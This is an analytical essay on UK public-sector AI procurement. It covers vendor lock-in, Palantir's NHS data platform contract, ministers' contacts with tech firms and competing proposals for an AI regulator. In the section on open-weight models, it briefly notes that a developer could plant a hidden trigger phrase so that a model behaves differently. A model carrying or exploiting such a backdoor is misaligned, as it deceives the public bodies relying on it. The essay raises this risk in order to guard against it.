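A public body that builds a service around one company's AI may later find that it costs more to leave than to stay. Mackenzie-Gray Scott worries that the British state is becoming dependent in this way on Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and Palantir. He writes that the UK has partnered with these American companies to attract investment, and that public bodies use their technology in exchange.

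A bargain between ministers and a supplier is hard to prove. The government's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, for example, is voluntary and doesn't require anyone to buy anything. But a hospital can come to depend on a supplier without one.

### What the contract figures measure

ORG's figure of £3.35 billion for more than 1,500 contracts comes from Tussell, a company that analyses government contracts. Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites an article by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland for the growth of more than 800% between 2018 and 2025. LawFuel's *UK AI News From Eversheds* gives the exact growth figure as 887% and also credits Tussell's data, so the £3.35 billion and growth figures don't corroborate each other.

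Tussell keeps a running total of the AI contracts that public bodies have awarded since January 2018. Horton's *UK public sector's £3.45 billion AI spend* (2025) reported an early total, and SUPC's *Public sector AI procurement hits record high* (2026) reported a later one. The latest is in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (2026), by Piggott of Tussell.

| Date of the count | Contracts | Total value |
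|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 1,309 | £3.45 billion |
| November 2025, used by ORG | Over 1,500 | £3.35 billion |
| January 2026 | 1,690 | £4 billion |
| October 2026 | 2,224 | £5.2 billion |

The total fell by £100 million in autumn 2025 although public bodies kept signing contracts, so Tussell must have removed or revalued some of the older ones.

The value of a contract is roughly what the buyer expects to pay over its whole life, and Computing's *UK government has awarded £573m in AI contracts this year* reports that some of these deals last several years. A seven-year contract worth £70 million might add only £10 million to this year's spending, and the buyer might pay less than £70 million in total if it leaves early. ORG's press release nevertheless described the growth in contract value as an increase in "public spending", and Coates (2025), in the Sky News report *Revealed*, had already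 called the £3.35 billion "spend".

Sources give different values for Palantir's contract for the NHS Federated Data Platform. NHS England's *Procurement* puts it at £330 million over seven years, while Piggott lists it at £182 million. In a Commons debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley said it was approaching £500 million.

The growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. Tussell's latest figures show that the value of new contracts rose almost nineteenfold, from £63 million in 2018 to £1.18 billion in 2025, so ORG's "more than 800%" is now an understatement. But the value rose only about 3% between 2021, when the Met Office signed a £1 billion contract with Microsoft, and 2025.

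Tussell identifies AI contracts by searching their titles and descriptions for keywords, including the names of products and companies. The totals depend heavily on what is counted as AI, and Piggott acknowledges that deciding this is "highly subjective". For 2025, Piggott counts 520 contracts worth £1.18 billion, but Pollard (2026), also writing for Tussell in *Public Sector AI Market Analysis 2026*, counted 435 worth £699 million. The search can also miss AI included in a department's general software licence, such as an assistant inside its email program.

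### How much the largest suppliers hold

Piggott's list of suppliers only partly supports the idea that a few American companies dominate.

| Supplier | Contracts since 2018 | Share of the £5.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | £1.03 billion | 20% |
| Palantir | £670 million | 13% |
| KPMG | £320 million | 6% |
| Hochtief | £300 million | 6% |
| Laboratory of the Government Chemist | £284 million | 5% |
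| The next five together | £939 million | 18% |

Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Oracle are not in the top ten, so each has won at most £111 million, the amount won by the supplier in tenth place. The six companies that Mackenzie-Gray Scott names therefore have at most 41% of the total. American suppliers have won £2.28 billion in all, and British suppliers just under £2.2 billion. A few months earlier, the Americans were almost £1 billion ahead.

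These shares are a poor measure of dependence. Nearly all of Microsoft's total comes from the Met Office contract for a weather-forecasting supercomputer. The rest is only about £30 million, yet Civil Service World's *The government's overreliance on firms like Palantir is undermining its vision* says Microsoft's and Amazon's office software and cloud services dominate the state's digital infrastructure. Tussell would also count a contract's full value as British if a British consultancy won it and built the product on an American model.

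A small contract can create more dependence than a large one. The Met Office can buy its next supercomputer from another supplier, but a council that runs every service through one company's software may be unable to switch, even if its contract is small.

### How lock-in builds up

Vendor lock-in usually develops through a series of reasonable decisions. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that schedules operations.

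1. The supplier converts the hospital's records into its own format. Another company would have to convert them again, and might lose details such as why a surgeon postponed an operation.
2. Engineers connect the system to the software for beds, staff rotas and test results. If there are twelve connections, a new supplier must rebuild and test all twelve.
3. Staff learn the system and design their routines around it. Suppliers often help with training. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced an agreement with Google Cloud to train up to 100,000 public sector workers in AI and digital skills by 2030, according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*.
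4. The supplier adds an AI assistant to a package of licences that the hospital already buys. A rival may have a better assistant, but it has to compete with one that seems free.
5. When the contract ends, the hospital gets its patient records back but not the logs of what the system recommended, the corrections staff made or the settings that adapted the model to local needs. The next supplier has to start again, and the hospital can no longer investigate old mistakes properly.

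If switching to a rival would cost the hospital £1.5 million, the existing supplier could charge up to £300,000 a year more than the rival over a five-year contract before switching saved money. The hospital might stay even if the rival's product was somewhat better.

Mackenzie-Gray Scott describes a related process called "reliance capture". As more people use a system, it generates more data, which improves the system and attracts more users, until society can hardly avoid it. He takes the idea from the private sector, and it applies less well where a public contract stops the supplier from using the data. The NHS contract, for example, bars Palantir from using NHS data to train AI models or develop new products. Lock-in can still develop under such contracts through data formats, connections between systems and staff training.

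### The NHS Federated Data Platform

The Federated Data Platform lets NHS staff in England search and combine data from separate systems. To schedule an operation, for example, a hospital may need information about the patient, the operating theatre and free beds, all stored in different places. Much of this is ordinary data management, but the health department confirmed in an August answer published by UK Parliament (2026) that the platform includes AI capability.

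NHS England awarded the contract in November 2023 to a consortium led by Palantir. NHS England committed to only three years, ending in March 2027, according to its *Contract explainer*. It could then extend the contract by two years and twice more by one year, up to March 2031. People often call the March 2027 decision on whether to extend a "break clause", according to *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, a briefing for MPs (Powell, 2026).

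NHS England says the contract prevents lock-in:

- The NHS can export its data at any time, and Palantir must help it move to another supplier.
- Hospitals keep their main patient records in separate systems.
- The NHS owns the Canonical Data Model, a common set of definitions for recording things like dates and beds.
- Other companies can offer applications through a "Solution Exchange".

The NHS has also published the data model online, as a minister said in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), so a new supplier can see how the data are organised. But Palantir keeps the rights to Foundry, the software the platform runs on.

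In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault where each hospital has a safe deposit box and uses the bank's tools to build things inside it. A hospital can take the contents to another bank, he said, but not all the tools. It may be unable to rebuild what it had, because its staff never fully understood how the tools worked.

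Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist who chairs the Open Data Institute, doubted that the Solution Exchange yet gave rivals a real chance to compete. He also advised MPs to get a guarantee that the NHS's data model contained none of the supplier's intellectual property. Hennessy agreed that hospitals with the least technology before the platform arrived were most at risk of lock-in. These hospitals also seem to benefit most, because almost any system is better than spreadsheets and paper.

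Two parliamentary committees recommended leaving Palantir's NHS contract in March 2027. According to Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip*, the Commons science and technology committee also wanted ministers to publish a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026. Responding to an earlier suggestion of leaving, Louis Mosley, who runs Palantir's British business, said it would "harm patient care", as reported in Digital Health News' *Government considers use of break clause in Palantir NHS contract* (2026).

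On 16 November, the health minister James Frith told MPs that Palantir's NHS contract would continue until 2029. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that Frith called the extension "a bridge, not the destination" and warned against "over-dependence". The search for a new supplier will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid. Palantir welcomed the decision as good news for patients and the NHS.

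Ministers had received a review that reportedly found it impractical to replace Palantir within four months, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026). The campaign group Foxglove called this nonsense. Writing for Foxglove in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, Hegarty (2026) pointed out that Palantir must provide up to 24 months of support after the contract ends, so the NHS didn't need a replacement by March 2027.

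Foxglove is right that ministers had another option. They could have let the contract end in March 2027, which would have committed them to ending the NHS's use of Palantir. But Palantir might have stayed just as long. If the NHS had used all 24 months of support, the company would have left in March 2029, when the two-year extension also ends.

The new timetable could cause the same problem again. If the search starts in July 2027 and takes 18 months, the NHS will choose a supplier in January 2029, at most three months before the extension ends. If it starts in December 2027, the choice will come in June 2029, after the extension has ended. Unless the 18 months include the move, the NHS will have less time than the four months that ministers thought impractical in 2026. It will probably need the support period or another extension.

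This is good evidence of lock-in, because the government felt unable to leave on time even though the contract had strong exit terms. It is also evidence of poor planning, since officials had known the date from the start. Neither lock-in nor poor planning shows that Palantir's product is bad. Imperial College London is leading an independent evaluation, but its final report is not due until 2029, after the NHS has started looking for a new supplier.

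### What ministers' meetings can show

Mackenzie-Gray Scott suggests that suppliers' access to ministers helps explain the government's choices. He cites a January 2026 *Guardian* investigation for the claim that companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have been meeting ministers more than once per working day.

Other counts are broadly consistent with this. City AM reports 161 meetings between technology companies or their lobbyists and ministers or senior officials in Labour's first six months, also a little over one per working day. Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* found 90 meetings in the same period between ministers and five companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) counted 15 meetings between Kyle and large American technology companies in the first three months of 2025.

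The official records also leave out some contacts, because political advisers don't have to declare private meetings with technology executives. Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks* reports that Chandra, then the prime minister's chief business adviser, had 16 such meetings in a year.

Kyle defended his meetings as the way to "deliver value for the public". A technology secretary needs to meet technology companies to do the job, and some meetings may involve criticism. A count of meetings includes those where a minister summons a company to complain about harmful content as well as those where he listens to a sales pitch.

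The *Guardian*'s headline comparison is more informative because it shows that technology companies had far more access to ministers than child safety groups did. Ministers who hear mostly from one side may come to share its view of what is practical. But the comparison doesn't show what the access achieved. Civil servants usually run tenders and score the bids, so a meeting with a minister doesn't necessarily affect who wins.

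Researchers could test for influence by comparing similar contracts. If companies that had recently met ministers won more often than rivals with equally good bids, or received more contracts without competition, that would be much stronger evidence. Influence over legislation is harder to test because nobody scores competing bids. The government has delayed an AI Bill, as many companies would like, but it also has its own reasons for wanting rapid adoption.

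### Buying AI in replaceable parts

Mackenzie-Gray Scott's sixth proposal would change how public bodies buy AI. The state would run an open-source platform, and suppliers would have to connect their products to it in standard ways. A department could then replace one part without rebuilding the rest. The state would also keep its data, the logs and the "model artefacts" (the files and settings produced while developing and adapting a model).

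For example, a council's system for answering letters might have separate parts for reading each letter, finding the relevant policy and drafting a reply. If a better drafting model appeared, the council could switch to it without changing the other parts. If a single product did everything, the council would have to replace the whole system or wait for its supplier to improve it.

Greater Manchester's NHS already does something similar. Hennessy told MPs that its data platform combines several technologies, so it can swap a component "without ruining the whole thing". Shadbolt cited the platform as proof that there are alternatives, though he noted that it was not entirely British. But the platform took years to develop, and it serves the body that plans local care, which has different needs from a hospital managing beds hour by hour. A hospital without good engineers might do better with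 a complete product, even if that meant some lock-in.

The state could not keep every part of an AI system it rented. OpenAI, for instance, would not give a council the weights of its best models, which are the numbers set during training. But the council could keep its instructions to the model, the examples it used to adapt it, and a set of test cases with correct answers. It could then try 1,000 old letters on a new model and check whether the replies were better. Logs of the system's use would contain personal data, so the council would need rules on how long to keep them.

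The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, already lets a public body demand most of this in a tender. It generally requires buyers to publish contracts worth more than £5 million and to report each year on the suppliers' performance. A buyer must explain to unsuccessful bidders how it assessed their bids, but it doesn't have to explain this to the public, so the Act only partly meets ORG's demand for transparency about why companies win.

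The Act does not require public bodies to avoid lock-in, and one exception favours the existing supplier. Public bodies may extend a system without competition if another company's product would be incompatible and cause disproportionate technical difficulties. This exception is sensible for a spare part, but a badly designed first purchase can then justify a second from the same company. ORG's proposal would be stronger if it required public bodies to show that they had tried to prevent the incompatibility.

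Many purchases also take place under arrangements that predate the Act, such as the Palantir contract and the government's purchasing system for AI. The Government Commercial Agency's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* says that system will now run until February 2029. Other contracts come through frameworks, which are lists of suppliers that have already passed initial checks. Piggott found that just over a third of AI contracts came through frameworks, compared with about a quarter of public contracts generally. Frameworks save time, but a small company that is not on the list can't bid.

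Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol whose work Mackenzie-Gray Scott cites, doubts that better purchasing can do so much. In a 2024 article he called responsible AI buying a "regulatory hallucination". Public buyers often lack the expertise to write technical requirements or check that a supplier meets them, and they may be keen to adopt the product anyway. A council with one procurement officer will also struggle to negotiate exit terms with Microsoft.

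Central government could negotiate those terms for everyone. Microsoft says the NHS already buys its services through a national pricing framework agreed with the government (Digital Health News, *MPs call for NHS to rely on UK tech firms*, 2025). A national agreement could also guarantee that each hospital gets its logs and settings when it leaves a supplier. Without such terms, a national discount may increase lock-in by making one company the obvious choice.

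Exit terms also need testing before the NHS signs a large contract. It could have the winning bidder move one hospital's working system to a rival product, then measure how long the move took and what stopped working. A promise of easy migration would be credible if the move took three weeks, but if it took nine months, ministers would know how early they had to decide whether to leave.

### Building open-source systems

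The seventh proposal is for the public sector to develop its own open-source alternatives to commercial AI. Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants public money spent on skills, infrastructure and models that last, and less of it on recurring fees for systems that officials can't inspect.

Government engineers already build some tools, such as the Incubator for AI's Consult, which sorts responses to public consultations into themes and whose code is public. But the *Guardian* reported in June 2025 that the incubator's tools ran on models from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Owning the application and renting the model is still better than buying a complete product, because the government's engineers can switch to a different model if the price rises.

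To stop renting AI models altogether, the government would need one it could run itself. Training one to compete with the best would cost far more than any British public body spends on AI, so the government would have to start with an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, which anyone can download, run and adapt. Developers usually don't publish the training data, so an open-weight model is less open than an open-source one. The government could examine the model more closely than a rented one, but it still couldn't fully explain the model's errors.

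By late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but were some months behind the leading American ones. That lag matters little for most office work, especially if the government takes 18 months to choose a supplier. Their Chinese origin matters more than the lag to an argument about sovereignty.

| Option | Can the developer cut off access? | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rented American model | Yes | Price rises, withdrawal or orders from the US government |
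| British product using a rented American model | Yes, indirectly | The same risks, but harder to see |
| American or European open-weight model on British servers | No | Weaker performance |
| Chinese open-weight model on British servers | No | Hidden flaws or bias, and public distrust |

Running a Chinese model in a British data centre does not in itself send data to China, and the developer can't switch off a copy that the government has already downloaded. But a developer could train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase, and ordinary tests might never include that phrase. The risk may be acceptable for sorting comments about a park but not for immigration or police work. The government would also depend on the developer for new versions.

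Ministers have not said clearly how much independence they want. Pinsent Masons reports that the government has refused, on national security grounds, to list the UK's sovereign capabilities or define its ambitions for them. The government also can't freely reserve contracts for British companies, because trade agreements and the Procurement Act generally protect American bidders from discrimination, with exceptions for national security. Frith said foreign companies would be able to bid for the next NHS contract.

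In-house systems also need expensive staff and computers. Suppose a team of engineers costs £2 million a year and running an open-weight assistant costs another £50 per user, while a commercial licence costs £200 per user. A council with 2,000 staff would pay £2.1 million for its own system or £400,000 for licences. If departments with 100,000 staff shared the system, they would pay £7 million instead of £20 million. In this example, building is cheaper above about 13,300 users, provided the in-house assistant is good enough for people to use.

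The government would have to recruit the engineers first, which it already struggles to do. According to Piggott, the autumn 2026 Budget provided £35 million to set up GovAI, which will help departments develop and buy AI. Public bodies awarded about £1.5 billion of AI contracts in the first ten months of the year, so GovAI could build a few shared tools but not replace most suppliers.

Public ownership would not remove every American supplier either. Isambard-AI, the publicly funded supercomputer in Bristol, is a Hewlett Packard Enterprise machine with Nvidia chips. But if a supplier has a dispute with ministers, a computer the state has bought keeps working, whereas a rented model may not.

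The government could start with common, low-risk tasks such as transcribing meetings or sorting consultation responses. An older model is often good enough for these, and thousands of officials could share one tool. For harder work, the government could keep renting the best models, as long as it had tested a replacement. This would leave the state less independent than Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants, but it would give departments an alternative when a supplier raised its prices.

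## Does the UK need a new AI law and a single regulator?

Mackenzie-Gray Scott's eighth and last proposal is a new public authority for AI, which would enforce the controls on each system and the new purchasing rules. Without it, a department could approve its own benefits checker, audit it leniently and renew it every year without outsiders noticing. Only an Act of Parliament could give the authority power over departments, councils and police forces, so the proposal depends on ministers agreeing to legislate.

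### An authority that could overrule departments

Mackenzie-Gray Scott wants the authority to be independent of government and industry, properly funded and accountable to Parliament. It could stop a public body from deploying an AI system, enforce audits and decide which uses to authorise. It might also oversee public contracts for AI. Experts from several disciplines would work there, and people affected by AI systems would help shape its rules.

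He does not trust ministers to oversee themselves, especially when they are close to suppliers. He also thinks the courts are too stretched to do the job and that judges may lack the technical knowledge to assess software. A single regulator would replace a mix of laws and self-regulation that is hard to follow.

The authority's scope is unclear, because in his summary it would "regulate AI", but the detailed proposal is mostly about the public sector. Its size depends heavily on which is meant. Judging by Tussell's counts, public bodies sign roughly 700 AI contracts a year. If each contract brings one new system, a fifth of the systems are high-risk, and checking one takes 30 working days, the authority would have 140 systems to check a year, which is work for about 19 people. It would also need extra staff at first to check the systems already running.

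A regulator for the whole economy would need to be far bigger. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, the communications regulator, estimated that online safety law alone covers about 150,000 services.

### Guarantor institutions

Mackenzie-Gray Scott compares the authority to a "guarantor institution", an idea developed by the constitutional scholar Tarunabh Khaitan. Khaitan starts from the problem that the people bound by some constitutional rules have both a motive and the means to undermine them. MPs who drew their own constituency boundaries, for example, would be tempted to draw safe seats. A guarantor institution is a body given the expertise, independence and powers to protect a particular rule of this kind. Electoral commissions and public auditors are typical examples. Some scholars call such bodies a "fourth branch" of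 the state because they sit outside the legislature, the government and the courts.

Public-sector AI has the features that worry Khaitan. A department saves money by checking its software less, and it holds the records that would reveal any harm the software caused. The people harmed are scattered and often don't know that software was involved.

The comparison with an electoral commission is weaker in one respect, because a commission protects one fairly specific thing. An AI authority would have to protect privacy, equality, property and fair procedure wherever software affected them, and its work would constantly overlap with that of bodies that already protect those rights.

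Britain also has no single written constitution that could protect the authority from ministers. In 2022, for instance, Parliament let ministers write a strategy statement that the Electoral Commission had to take into account. An AI authority's independence would depend largely on who appointed its leaders and set its budget. MPs approve the budget of the National Audit Office, whose head is an officer of the House of Commons. Ministers fund the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) and appoint its members. Proposal eight requires accountability to Parliament but does not specify which of these arrangements to use. The National Audit Office's arrangement is much closer to what Mackenzie-Gray Scott seems to want.

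The new authority could stop an elected minister's programme, whereas even the National Audit Office can only criticise a department. That power is awkward for an argument that relies so heavily on democratic legitimacy. Parliament could let the minister overrule the authority after publishing reasons and winning a Commons vote. Ministers would rarely do this for a minor tool, and if they did it for a major one, the public would at least know who had taken the risk.

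Proposal eight also doesn't mention devolution. Scotland runs its own health service and police, so Westminster would normally seek the Scottish Parliament's consent before giving a UK authority power over their software.

### The promised AI Bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules only for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech of 17 July 2024, quoted by Rijo, the new government said only that it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developers. In January 2025, the government promised to consult on such a law in its response to Matt Clifford's action plan. In June 2025, the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed legislation by at least a year because they wanted a broader bill.

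The government has been slow to keep its promise of an AI Bill, which it had still not introduced by early December 2026. But ministers never promised a regulator for public-sector AI, so ORG needs to win that argument on its merits.

Backbenchers have tried to fill the gap. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, introduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in November 2023. It passed the Lords but fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 election, and he reintroduced it in March 2025. In *AI Regulation Report 2* (2025), Holmes explains that the bill's first clause would create an AI Authority to monitor how well the whole regulatory framework works.

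The AI Authority in Holmes's bill would mainly coordinate. It would make sure that existing regulators took account of AI, align their approaches and look for gaps between their responsibilities. Dame Chi Onwurah asked about these gaps in February, and Narayan could not point to any single analysis of them. The authority would not have the power to block a department's system, a power that is central to ORG's proposal.

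Mackenzie-Gray Scott describes the bill as stalled, and few private members' bills become law without government support. Holmes has continued to push for legislation, and when he opened a Lords debate on 4 June, he called for a bill that set broad principles for every sector (Hansard, 2026).

The government later told Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, in a letter of 23 September that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). Two weeks after that, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on which risks to address and how far the rules should go.

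The government has sought narrower powers in the meantime. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October it proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. This might help the state investigate a dangerous model, but it would do little for someone whose council had bought a bad housing tool.

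### What Parliament's human rights committee recommended

The Joint Committee on Human Rights proposed a much larger law in its report of 14 September. Its AI Bill would cover private companies as well as public bodies, and would regulate systems according to their risk. A shopping assistant would face light rules, while a system that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could supply or use it. According to Rijo, the committee wants the Act to contain broad principles and leave the detail to codes of practice, which regulators can update more quickly.

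Every organisation in the supply chain would have a duty of due diligence, requiring it to look for risks to human rights and act on them. The duty would vary with the organisation's role and the seriousness of the risk. With a CV-screening tool, for example, the developer might have to test the model for bias, the company that adapted it to test the finished product, and the employer to monitor the results. The committee suggests the EU's AI Act as a starting point for defining these duties.

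It would also ban some uses, after a public consultation on which ones. The candidates are subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and the "inappropriate" use of profiling or biometric data. The most important public-sector cases would depend on how Parliament defined "inappropriate". The ban might cover both police facial recognition and the models that flag benefit claims, or neither.

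| | ORG's paper | The committee's report |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Public bodies and their suppliers | Public bodies and private companies, from developer to user |
| Before use | Impact assessment, and approval for each use | Prior approval for high-risk systems |
| During use | Audits, incident reports, and expiry dates for high-risk approvals | Monitoring by the regulator |
| Supply chain | Duties on providers and deployers, mostly left undefined | Due diligence, graded by role and risk |
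| Bans | None in the eight proposals, but a "red line" for debate | Several uses, and very powerful AI that could escape human control |
| Telling people | Useful, but not the main remedy | Compulsory where the effects are significant |
| Regulator | Can block systems, enforce audits and authorise uses | Can set codes, demand transparency and punish wrongdoing |
| Regulator's independence | From government and industry, with accountability to Parliament | Independent, with a basis in statute |

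The two plans mostly agree on what a regulator should be, but the committee pays more attention to the individual. It wants the regulator to be the central point of contact for anyone with a concern about AI, according to UK Parliament's summary. This would meet a practical need for people such as the Uber Eats driver who could not log in to work because facial recognition software failed to recognise him. The EHRC supported him, and its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that his only obvious remedy was a court case he could not have afforded alone.

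ORG goes further than the committee on what happens after a system is launched. The committee's main recommendations include no expiry date for approvals and nothing like ORG's plan for open-source systems. But the committee's approach to prior approval is more practical, because low-risk tools would not have to wait. ORG's paper applies impact assessments to public-sector systems in general, although its author has a method for telling risky tasks from safe ones.

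The committee also spans a broader political range than ORG's three forewords. The Joint Committee on Human Rights lists twelve members: six Labour, three Conservative, two Liberal Democrat and one crossbencher. Ten were present when it agreed the report. This shows that a proposal for an AI regulator can attract support from the right as well as the left, though committee members don't speak for their parties.

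The committee's most ambitious recommendation is to ban the development of very powerful systems, such as artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, that risk causing widespread and very serious harm. Its chair, Alex Sobel, has introduced a separate private member's bill against superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. There are serious arguments for such a ban, but a government that relies on American companies for early access to their models will be reluctant to pass it. If Parliament put the ban and the rules for councils in one bill, an argument about the ban could delay the rules for years.

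A separate Act for public-sector AI would be easier to pass and could contain nearly everything in ORG's paper, but it would put few direct duties on developers. Parliament could partly make up for this by setting conditions on what the state buys. For example, it could forbid police forces from buying facial recognition software unless the maker let an independent laboratory test it for bias. The maker could refuse and sell elsewhere, but no British force would then be relying on an untested product. People applying for a job or a loan would still need the committee's wider law.

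### The case for the existing regulators

The Committee on Standards in Public Life concluded in 2020 that the UK did not need a new AI regulator. It wanted every regulator to adapt to AI in its own field, with help from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body that would be made independent by statute. Ministers can cite this conclusion, but the government never gave the centre statutory independence and later absorbed it into a department under another name. The recommendation also predates ChatGPT by more than two years.

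The main argument for relying on existing regulators is that they know their fields. A medical regulator understands why missing a tumour is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, while a general AI inspector would have to learn this. Ofcom already employs about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, who are scarce, and a new authority would compete with it for them.

A new regulator could also duplicate existing checks. The maker of scan-reading software must already satisfy medical device rules, while the hospital using it answers to the health inspectorate for its care and to the ICO for its patients' data. Another regulator could add months of paperwork without adding protection. It could avoid this by accepting the medical approval and checking only what that approval didn't cover. Breeze proposed something similar, saying Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate to Ofcom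 the matters it already understood.

Setting up a new system of regulation is also slow. Ministers published their plans for online safety in April 2019, and companies' first main safety duties took effect in March 2025, even though the regulator, Ofcom, already existed. A new AI authority could easily take as long, while a larger budget for existing regulators could start to help within a year.

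The regulators' evidence to the human rights committee on 4 February 2026 supports more funding for at least one of them, the EHRC. Its budget has been £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed for its legal functions, and it has since taken on more work. Stephenson called this a 35% cut over ten years. On her figure, the commission would need about £26 million to restore its spending power, but she expected only a small rise in the coming year. She also said the government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before the 2025 Spending Review but had not done so with the EHRC.

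That weakens the government's case for relying on existing regulators, because the EHRC is the body most directly concerned with biased software. Stephenson said that with more money, the EHRC could examine social security and criminal justice more closely. She gave the example of HM Revenue and Customs, which tried to find people who had claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the claimant had not left permanently. Some had come home through Ireland, so the travel records did not show their return.

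Breeze said Ofcom had the resources to keep up with AI, though the pace of change was its biggest challenge. William Malcolm of the ICO said it could always do more with more resources, but thought its powers were sufficient where personal data was involved. The 2025 data Act was about to let the ICO compel witnesses and make a company pay for an independent technical report on its system. These reports would be similar to the audits ORG wants, but the ICO would get them only when it chose to investigate.

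Computer Weekly reported that the regulators favoured a coordinating body over a single super-regulator. In the transcript of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, however, Breeze and Stephenson both called the question a live debate, and Malcolm did not say which model he preferred. All three had an interest in the answer, because a powerful new authority might take over some of their work.

Coordination between them is already patchy. The ICO, Ofcom, the Competition and Markets Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority share expertise on AI through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The EHRC is not a member, although it has worked with the forum on a fairness project. Breeze thought four members was about right because a larger group would be harder to coordinate. Holmes, in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, notes that in 2024 the government asked 13 regulators for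 their approaches to AI. He argues that so many regulators, most of them without expertise in AI, amount to "no competent regulator at all". That is too harsh on Ofcom and the ICO, but it reasonably describes what a benefit claimant faces.

### Who could stop the benefits checker?

Suppose an AI tool checks benefit claims, and half of its errors affect claimants with irregular earnings. The Information Commissioner's Office could examine the data, and the National Audit Office could examine the savings. Equality law does not protect people for having irregular earnings, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission could act if, for example, most of these claimants were women. None of these bodies is responsible for deciding whether the tool is good enough to refuse people benefits, and none could prevent its launch.

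More money would help these bodies find the problem sooner, but it would not give them the power to stop it. Parliament could give the ICO that power through an amendment of a few clauses, without creating a new regulator. Public bodies must already consult the ICO on high-risk projects, but Malcolm confirmed that it has "no veto as such" over them.

| Option | Could it stop the checker before launch? | Main weakness |
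|---|---|---|
| More money for existing regulators | No | Finds faults only after people have suffered from them |
| Holmes's coordinating authority | No | Depends on other regulators' powers |
| A veto for the ICO over high-risk public systems | Yes | Expertise is in personal data, not in whether benefit decisions are right |
| ORG's authority | Yes | Takes years to set up, and overlaps with other regulators |
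| The committee's regulator | Yes | Has the whole economy to cover, so public services may get little attention |

An ICO veto would be the quickest way to test whether prior approval works. Most harmful decisions about individuals involve personal data, so the veto would cover many of the same systems as the authority ORG proposes. If the ICO approved nearly everything, or took a year over each application, Parliament would learn this before creating a new institution that relied on prior approval.

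The strongest reason to go further is independence from the government of the day. The EHRC's frozen budget shows that ministers can weaken a regulator without changing its legal powers. They could do the same to a single AI authority, and the damage would be greater because there would be no other regulator to fall back on. Parliament should therefore settle who controls the authority's budget before giving it any other regulator's work.

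### What people tell pollsters

Both sides can find support in the polls. ORG's most striking figure, the 87% who backed a law requiring proof of safety before release, comes from an early 2025 YouGov survey that ControlAI, the group behind Sobel's bill, commissioned. The question was about AI developers, so the answers show little about whether people want a regulator to approve a council's software. Mackenzie-Gray Scott reports the result but not the question's full wording.

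The survey by the Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute is more useful. The 72% who said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI could choose several measures, so they did not necessarily prefer laws to the others. In the same survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. That is close to the power ORG wants for its authority, though the question did not distinguish between an existing regulator and a new one.

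Ministers can also cite the same research. Large majorities thought AI was beneficial for assessing cancer risk and for police facial recognition, which Siân Berry would ban. People can want both a technology and rules for it, so these answers are consistent with the others. But they suggest that a regulator that blocked popular uses would lose public support.

None of these questions mentioned a drawback. Most people will agree that a product should be safe before anyone sells it, just as they will agree that public services should be quick. Parliament would learn much more from asking people whether an independent regulator should approve software that decides benefit claims, even if approval delayed the software by three months and claimants had to wait longer in the meantime.

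### The overdue reply

On 17 November, three days after the government's reply to the human rights committee was due, ten campaigners and experts wrote to Burnham, with a copy to Narayan, to complain about the delay. Open Rights Group published their letter on 1 December, with a link to its own petition to the prime minister. The signatories include senior figures from Big Brother Watch, Privacy International, the Public Law Project and ORG itself. They want an AI Bill that would, at a minimum:

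- put binding duties on everyone involved in an AI system, from design to use;
- prohibit AI that is fundamentally incompatible with human rights;
- guarantee an independent regulator with enough power and money;
- ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI;
- contain no exemptions that would weaken the protection of rights.

The letter adds pressure but little new evidence. Two signatories, Silkie Carlo and Alexandrine Pirlot de Corbion, were witnesses in the inquiry, so it is unsurprising that they endorse its result. The government's delay of a few weeks in replying is weak evidence for the signatories' suggestion that it may systematically overlook human rights, because governments often reply late to parliamentary committees.

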